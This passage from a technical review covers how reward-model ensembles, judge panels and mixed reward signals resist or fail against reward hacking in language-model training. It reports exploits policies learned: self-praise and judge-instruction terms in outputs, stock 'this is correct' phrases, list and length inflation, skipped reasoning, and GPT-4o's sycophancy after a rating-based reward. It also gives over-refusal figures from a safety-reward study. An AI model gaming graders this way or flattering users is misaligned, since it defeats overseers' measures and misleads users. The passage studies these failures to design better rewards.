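With five judges and σ = 1, the expected variance of the judges' scores around their average is 0.8 if their errors are independent and 0.08 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. But the error variance of the average rises from 0.2 to 0.92 between the same two cases. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get a much less reliable average.

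Detecting an error that all members of an ensemble share requires information from outside the ensemble. The obvious source is a stronger judge, but it makes mistakes too. If it underrates an answer, every member of the ensemble seems to overrate that answer, so random error in the judge looks exactly like a shared error in the ensemble.

Two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. Subtracting each measure from the ensemble's average score gives two estimates of the ensemble's error on every answer. Both estimates contain the real error, but each has its own measure's noise, so their covariance (how much they vary together) equals the variance of the real error. If the real error has a variance of 0.6 and each measure's noise has a variance of 0.5, comparing the ensemble with one measure gives 1.1, while the covariance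 gives the correct 0.6.

The method came within 0.002 of the true value in simulations, but Afrin and Shihab have not made it work on a real task. They tried it on school mathematics problems, using the correct answers as one measure and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, too large for the estimate to be useful. They calculate that a useful estimate would need about 100,000 pairs.

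Good outside measures are also hard to find for open-ended tasks. The researchers compared two reward models from different families, neither of which belonged to the ensemble. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly towards opposite rankings.

Contradictions can sometimes reveal errors that models share, without an outside measure such as an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests models on pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were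 false. The check misses errors when models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It also works only for claims that have a clear opposite, which rules out most of what a reward model grades.

### What ensembles of reward models achieved

The best-known experiments with reward model ensembles are from 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards. They are outdated, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues still cited them in December 2026 as a reason not to run new experiments.

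*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a large gold reward model replaces human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

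They merged the five scores in three ways. One was the *mean*. Another was the *worst case*, which is the lowest of the five scores. The third was the mean minus a *variance penalty*:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

Suppose all five reward models give the right answer, A, a score of 0.8. Four of them give the wrong answer, D, a 0, but the fifth mistakenly gives it a 5. Averaging chooses D, whose mean is 1.0 against 0.8 for A. The worst-case method, which uses the lowest score, chooses A, with 0.8 against 0. The variance penalty with λ at 0.5 also chooses A, because D's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its reward to −1. But if all five reward models gave D a 5, all three methods would choose D, because its lowest score would be 5 and its variance would be zero.

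With best-of-n, using the worst-case score or a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. Using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% in final gold reward with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Most of the benefit came from the first four reward models in the ensemble.

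The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the worst-case score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

Measurements of disagreement among the reward models support the reasoning behind the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some reward models overrated and others did not.

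Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. This let them compare two types of five-member ensemble. In a *pretraining ensemble*, the members came from separate pretraining runs. In a *fine-tuning ensemble*, they shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

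On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. Among the largest ones for summarising forum posts, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time. They also disagreed more after a policy had trained against one of them. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that they scored higher than the other models did.

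The type of ensemble made a modest difference. Each single reward model or ensemble chose among sampled summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the starting model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, against 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores fell during optimisation most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining ensembles.

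The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers found more reward hacking when they used a prompted judge instead. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can therefore make the ensemble look better than it is.

Some exploits worked on every reward model in an ensemble, even a pretraining ensemble. When the policy was trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy.

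The preference for lists is surprising because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models couldn't have learned it from a simple imbalance in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Disagreement within an ensemble is a good indicator of uncertainty about close calls, but the models can all give similar, confident scores to answers unlike any they were trained on.

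The source of the labels may explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the same gold model that later measured success, so the labels matched the true reward except for random noise added deliberately. Human comparisons contain systematic preferences as well as random noise. Every member of an ensemble trained on those comparisons can learn the same preferences, so averaging will not remove them.

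Pretraining five models takes a lot of computation, and scoring each answer with a five-member ensemble takes about five times as much as scoring it with one model. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM (weight-averaged reward models), which averages the members' weights instead of their scores. This produces a single network that takes no more computation to run than one member. But a given weight usually has different functions in separately pretrained networks, so simple weight averaging needs members with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on weight averaging has covered only such members. WARM therefore gives up separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in their experiments.

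Afrin and Shihab (2026) also found a modest benefit in a small test. They had five scoring models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very weak model, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the five models' average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using one model. Averaging also reduced overrating.

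Equal weights aren't always sensible, particularly if some members are much weaker than others. Wang and colleagues, whose study gave the accuracy formula above, had four small language models score answers to school mathematics problems by the probability each model assigned to them. When a Gemma model wrote the answers, equal weights gave 55.5% accuracy, while weights tuned on 200 problems with known answers gave 62.8%. When the strongest of the four models wrote the answers, the choice of weights made almost no difference.

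### A panel of judges as the only reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a panel of prompted judges is harder to exploit than a single judge. They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. A judge was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

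At first, the method worked well even with the policy as its only judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a run that used the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

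They then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges, which were the policy itself and one frozen model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This average is harder to game than an ordinary one because the policy loses a lot of reward if even one judge gives its answer a very low probability. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 31%.

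The panel's reward rose more smoothly than the single judge's, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found formulas that most of the judges accepted, even though the judges came from different developers. The panel was small, one of its members was the policy itself, and the others were not strong models, so better judges might have delayed the collapse. But the experiment shows that using models from several developers isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

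Showing one judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked better than adding three more judges. When the researchers went back to a single judge and gave it the answers to 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly during long training. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. One likely reason is that the policy's stock phrases worked on any problem, so penalising them on a few problems was enough to discourage them everywhere. This suggests that adding a different kind of reward signal may help more than adding another judge.

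### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Developers can't easily measure shared errors on open-ended tasks, but researchers have measured them on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors are substantially correlated, especially among more accurate models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for a panel of nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tests were about drawing inferences from short texts, with labels from 100 people per item. The fourth was RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. Kohli converted the average correlation into a number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent judges that would give an equally reliable average:

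$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulated panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently.

| Test | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
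| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was worth two to two and a half independent judges and never clearly beat its best member. But a developer without labelled data doesn't know which member is best, so the average member is also a fair comparison. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random.

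Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

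Ambiguous items may explain part of this, since a judge could reasonably disagree with the majority of human labellers on them. But even on items where at least 80% of labellers agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. RewardBench, which has clearer labels, had the highest correlation of the four.

Language models' errors are also correlated in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are harder to interpret, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster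 wrong in the same direction. For example, if three models all gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they shared no flaw.

Pairwise correlations can also miss the worst cases, in which all members fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and every pair of them has uncorrelated errors. All three still fail together a quarter of the time if the third judge is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. They never fail together if the third is wrong exactly when only one of the others is wrong.

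*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge with no reference answer often needs the same skill.

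How much judges' errors overlap depends partly on how the question is asked. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when top models had to choose between two candidates and two models were both wrong, they made the same wrong choice more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the models could also decline to choose, they made the same mistake less often than chance would predict. Forcing a verdict may therefore create some of the overlap, and letting judges abstain might make a panel more useful. None of these studies tested this while training a policy against the judges.

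All these measurements depend on correct labels. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gave the right answer is counted as making the same error. Noise in a single stronger judge also looks like a shared error. These problems probably make some of the correlations too high, but they can't explain why models so often choose the same wrong option on correctly labeled questions.

Even when models from different developers do have less correlated errors, the practical benefit can be small. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

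$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues tested this using simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

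The formula shows why accuracy matters as much as diversity. Suppose two judges from the same family each accept 20% of false claims and have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both judges. Replacing one with an equally accurate judge from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share that gets past both to 8.2%. Replacing it with a judge from the same family that accepts 15% of false claims lowers that share to 8.1%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

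## Does combining different kinds of reward signal help?

Even judges from different developers make many of the same errors, so developers often combine different kinds of signal, which might share fewer errors. A combination is worth the extra effort only if it does better than its best single signal, so comparisons with single signals matter more here than final scores.

### The argument for a blend

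*GLM-5*, published in February 2026, combines three kinds of reward signal and aims to offset the weaknesses of each. According to the paper, rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a deterministic program can test. Learned reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. Judges, which the paper calls generative reward models, are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more.

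Combining reward signals is easier to justify as a way to reduce noise than as a way to prevent reward hacking. Averaging a judge's scores with steadier ones reduces their random variation. Whether it also makes the reward model harder to exploit depends on whether the other signals detect the exploit and how much weight they have.

The section on the reward system includes no comparison of the blend with rules, reward models or judges alone, and it omits the weights and the formula. The developers call factual correctness a prerequisite because a polished answer with errors can mislead the user, but they don't explain whether the reward enforces this requirement or just adds a correctness score to the others.

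Their ranking of judges above reward models is also too general. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies overoptimised against every judge that scored without reasoning first.

### Separate signals for separate prompts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on mathematics, code and logic with two equally weighted, rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. One rule checked the result, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running code on test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

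Trained with these rules alone, a preliminary model called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students. Rules can evidently support large gains on problems that a program can check, but the result doesn't show whether adding a carefully limited reward model would have improved the score further.

R1-Zero wrote poorly and mixed Chinese with English, so the developers used more reward signals for the final model, but mostly used them on different prompts. They still used rules to reward answers to mathematics prompts, while for general prompts they used a reward model for either helpfulness or safety. The only signal they added on all prompts was the share of words in the intended language. This reward made answers easier to read but did not make the measure of correctness more reliable. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept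 the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

Every prompt updates the same network, so applying the signals to separate prompts didn't keep the damage from spreading. When the developers trained with the helpfulness reward model, its reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This limits how long the policy can exploit the reward model but doesn't fix the reward model's flaws.

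The helpfulness reward model was trained on judgments from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, which compared each pair of answers four times in random order. The developers kept 66,000 pairs with clear verdicts and balanced lengths. If they had combined this reward model with DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, the two signals would probably have rewarded many of the same qualities, even though they are different kinds of signal.

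### How HERO ranks answers within groups

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combined a reward model with a checker for mathematics, giving the checker more influence over the reward. They called the method HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimisation).

A test of both signals used 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard for a program to verify. The best checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A stricter checker accepted only 10.1% of the right answers. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a high threshold, it accepted 62.4% of the right answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones. The checker's mistakes were therefore almost all rejections of right answers, while many of the reward model's were acceptances of wrong ones. This difference makes combining them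 promising.

HERO uses the two signals in this order:

1. The checker divides the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones.
2. Within each group, the method rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score s.
3. It converts s into a reward in a narrow range around the checker's verdict:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

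4. It gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary more.

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for easy-to-verify training problems and 0.1 for the others. At 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

In the train example, the checker accepted only A, and the reward model gave A, B, C and D scores of 1, −3, 0 and 2. HERO gives A a reward of 0.95, because A is alone in the accepted group, so the group has no spread and s is 0. It gives B −0.05, C 0.01 and D 0.05. The reward model's scores can no longer rank D, the polished wrong answer, above A. But D still ranks above C, the right answer in unusual wording, and C stays in the rejected group whatever score the reward model gives it.

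The narrow range offers less protection when the checker rejects everything. Suppose the policy had written only B, C and D. A checker alone would give all three a 0, so GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt. HERO's rewards differ slightly, but GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which is also tiny. The advantages are about −1.30 for B, 0.16 for C and 1.14 for D. Standard GRPO would therefore follow the reward model as strongly as if the range were wide, and encourage the confident mistake.

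The same division affects the fourth step. The weight for a prompt depends on σ, the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for its answers, compared with a running average σ̄:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}$$

The paper limits the weight, w, to between 0.5 and 2 in the main text but between 0.4 and 3 in the appendix. As written, the method multiplies every reward for a prompt by w. Dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards would cancel w exactly, so the weight can matter only if the implementation applies it after the division or skips the division. If it skips the division, the reward model's influence also stays small when every response to a prompt is rejected.

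A wide spread in scores is also an imperfect sign of a useful prompt, because it may come from large errors by the reward model rather than differences in answer quality.

### What HERO gained over each ingredient

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of 2,000 problems. One set was easy for a program to verify, one was hard, and the third was an equal mix of both. In the table, the first number in each cell is average accuracy on four easy-to-verify tests, and the second is average accuracy on two hard-to-verify tests, where GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

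| Reward signal | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| Reward model (7B) | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Prompted judge (7B) | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 58.0 / 63.3 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

In every column, HERO beats both of the signals it combines. Its lead over the checker is largest on the easy tests after training on hard-to-verify problems, where the checker alone left the model slightly worse than before. That column is a severe test for the checker, because the researchers ran a checker on sampled solutions and kept the problems whose solutions failed. Some of those problems may have been hard to solve as well as hard to verify.

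The prompted judge, which HERO doesn't use, is a stronger baseline. With mixed training problems, training with the judge alone scored within a point of HERO on both kinds of test. With easy-to-verify training problems, HERO led by almost four points. A developer who can afford to run a judge may therefore gain little from combining a checker with a reward model, depending on the training problems.

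A second policy, with 8 billion parameters and much weaker at mathematics, also did better with HERO than with either reward signal alone. The average gains over the better signal ranged from about 2 to almost 6 points. But after training on easy-to-verify problems, the policy did worse with HERO than with either signal alone on one of the two hard-to-verify tests, and much better on the other.

Simply adding the two signals didn't help much. The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model after training on easy-to-verify problems. The last column covers only HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-verify tests.

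| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, 10% weight on the checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% weight on the checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% weight on the checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum beat the checker alone by only 0.4 points on each measure, which is too little to matter. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and the researchers sampled one answer to each, so the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. HERO's 12-point lead over the checker is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 3.8-point gain from prompt weighting could be chance.

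Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. In a separate comparison, varying the reward among rejected answers while giving all accepted ones the same reward raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on HardVerify-Math. This fits the idea that a checker alone provides no training signal on prompts where it rejects every answer. A better reward model wasn't needed, since replacing the 7-billion-parameter one with a version ten times as large changed the scores by less than two points, up on the easy tests and down on HardVerify-Math.

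It is less clear why the ranking helps. Tao and colleagues show that the reward model usually scores accepted answers above rejected ones, with an average AUC of 0.79, but the checker already separates those two groups. HERO uses the reward model to rank answers within each group, and this AUC doesn't measure how accurate that ranking is.

### Accuracy is not resistance to hacking

All these comparisons measure accuracy. Tao and colleagues show reward hacking in a different set of runs, where the reward model was the only signal. With hard-to-verify training problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. With easy-to-verify training problems, accuracy stayed near 80%.

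The main results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for a policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model. That score must come from a checkpoint before the collapse or from a different run. The table therefore compares policies before reward hacking ruined the weakest one, and doesn't show how long HERO would train without collapsing.

HERO might still collapse when trained on hard-to-verify problems. If the checker rejects every answer to most of these prompts, the reward model's scores alone determine which answers training encourages, much as they did in the runs that collapsed. HERO's advantage over the reward model was also smallest on these training problems, at 1.7 points on the easy tests and 2.8 on the hard ones. A long HERO run on the same problems, with accuracy measured throughout, would show whether the checker still prevents a collapse.

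The same experiments are relevant to the claim that judges are harder to hack than reward models. Testing that claim requires training the same policy against each for equally long and tracking the true reward throughout. Tao and colleagues trained the same policy on the same problems against a reward model and a prompted judge, both with 7 billion parameters. The policy trained against the judge scored higher on every average, by 0.5 to 2.9 points on the easy tests and 0.8 to 9.3 points on the hard ones.

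This is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it. The judge probably had the reference answer, as verifiers usually do, while the reward model assessed each solution without one. The experiment also compared final accuracy, not the rate of hacking, and some judges are exploited much faster than others. On each of the four easy tests, the reward model's score is identical for hard-to-verify and mixed training problems, which suggests a copying error.

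### A judge with a small objective anchor

Qwen-AgentWorld is a model that simulates computer environments. Given an agent's command, for example, it predicts what the terminal would print. Most of its reward comes from a judge that scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). The average score, multiplied by 5, gives a reward between 5 and 25. Some training examples also have a program that checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The developers combine the judge's and the program's rewards at a ratio of 9 to 1.

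If this ratio is a weighting within each reward, the program has limited influence. A policy that fails the program's test loses 2.5 points, but it can recover them by raising the judge's average score by about 0.56 on the 1-to-5 scale. The program would still help against an exploit that raised the average by less than that, but not against one that raised every score by a full point.

The developers saw the policy exploit the judge by inserting self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating terms from the judge's instructions. In response, they made several changes at once. The program supplied part of the reward, the judge graded predictable content by exact match, and a filter passed only the prediction to the judge. They don't report how often self-praise occurred before or after these changes, so the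 program's contribution is unknown.

The account of the reward design compares the mixed reward with two other ways of using a judge, but not with the rubric without the program. In the first, the judge picked which of two predictions was closer to the real output, one by the current policy and one by its starting version, and training converged slowly. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely converged because the judge rejected too many accurate predictions. The mixed reward trained more stably than either, but the detailed rubric alone could explain that.

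The developers' benchmark scores predictions on the same five dimensions as the training reward. The judge compares each prediction with the real output, which should expose some errors. Still, a policy that learned to get high scores from a rubric judge could do better on this benchmark without simulating the environment more faithfully.

### Penalties for known hacks

Developers can write a penalty for each exploit they have seen instead of adding a general judge. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice medical questions. They wanted the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. They penalized two hacks: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside that section.

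$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{correct}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

A small language model detects the first hack by measuring how similar the reasoning is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The second penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

Even in theory, the penalties don't always remove the incentive to hack the reward. Suppose the policy states the right answer without reasoning, and the similarity is 0.8. If the answer still receives the full correctness reward of 1, the total reward is 0.6, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer receives 0. The published formula doesn't define the correctness reward for a right answer in the wrong format, such as this one.

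The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. They measured hacking as well as accuracy, which the HERO comparison did not. The table shows the rates with and without the penalties.

| Model and test questions | Accuracy without → with penalties | Hacking without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
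| Qwen, same source | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen, other source | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama, same source | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama, other source | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties reduced hacking in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Llama on questions from the other source, hacking increased and accuracy fell. On questions from the familiar source, the penalties lowered Llama's hacking rate to 6%, which was still above its 3% rate before any of this training.

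The baseline's training is also unclear. Tarek and Beheshti describe the baseline in one place as fine-tuned on worked examples and in another as also trained with a correctness reward. Only a comparison with the second version would isolate the effect of the penalties.

A more basic problem is that the same detectors determined the penalties and measured the hacking rates. If the policy had learned to state the answer early in words unlike the stock phrases, the measured rate would have fallen without any improvement in reasoning. Human readers offer some independent evidence. Fifteen participants made 150 comparisons and preferred the penalised Llama model's answers more than five times as often as the original model's. But the original model had received no fine-tuning, so their preference doesn't show what the penalties added.

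### Rules for a second quality

An earlier mixture from OpenAI combined signals mainly to cover different qualities. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They already had a reward model for helpfulness, and they added scores based on short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".

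Despite the name, no program checked these rules. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φ_i is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and w_i is its weight. The researchers generated good and bad answers to each prompt and fitted the weights so that the total, including the helpfulness score, put the answers in the right order. Fitting takes the reward model's existing preferences into account, unlike a fixed ratio chosen in advance. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to tune the language model's instructions.

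Members of the team compared three policies without knowing which had written each answer:

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Reward model also trained on human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The mixture made the policy safer than the reward for helpfulness alone did, but raised unnecessary refusals by about one point. The human comparisons made it safer still but far more prone to refuse. Part of the mixture's gain came from also fine-tuning the policy on ideal answers, which made a smaller model moderately safer even without the rules.

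Mu and colleagues also tested the rules without the reward model's helpfulness score on safety-related prompts, again with the smaller model, and unnecessary refusals increased slightly. This suggests that the rules discouraged unsafe answers while the helpfulness score discouraged needless refusals. The experiment measured safety and refusals, but it did not test whether a policy trained for longer would exploit the language model that graded answers against the rules. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, so the grader's quality did matter.

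### Combining signals inside the reward model

The mixtures so far combine scores after each signal has produced one. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single reward model on both the usual human choices between two answers and human numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity.

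The network has two outputs, one predicting which answer people prefer and the other predicting the ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, so the shared part of the network has to represent the information used for both predictions. The ratings added labels only to answers that were already in the comparison data.

This study measured overoptimisation by optimising a 2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy reward model, with both PPO and best-of-n, and tracking the policy's score under a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The prompts came from a different dataset than the proxies' training data, which makes the test harder. The single-signal baseline was a reward model trained only on the comparisons.

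The jointly trained model gave the highest gold scores under both methods. ODIN, which separates length from quality, did poorly again, and its gold score fell during PPO.

Averaging the scores of two separately trained reward models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, had mixed results. Gold scores rose steadily under PPO, but with best-of-n the pair did worse than the comparison model alone. Ratings are scarce, so the model trained on them was weak, and averaging gave its errors as much weight as the better model's scores. Training one network jointly on both kinds of data avoided this problem. The jointly trained network's preference output alone worked about as well as the average of its two outputs, so the ratings seem to have helped by improving the shared network rather than by adding a second score.

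Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. It states that an answer's average predicted rating, r_m, can't fall too far below a multiple of its preference score, r_s:

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee is weak because a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality: the theorem assumes the network's internal features are bounded, which makes both scores bounded. The theorem would explain resistance to hacking only if ε were small for real reward models. The experiments are better evidence, although they used small policies.

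## Does it matter how the signals are combined?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and started to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on reward signals from a variety of sources, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

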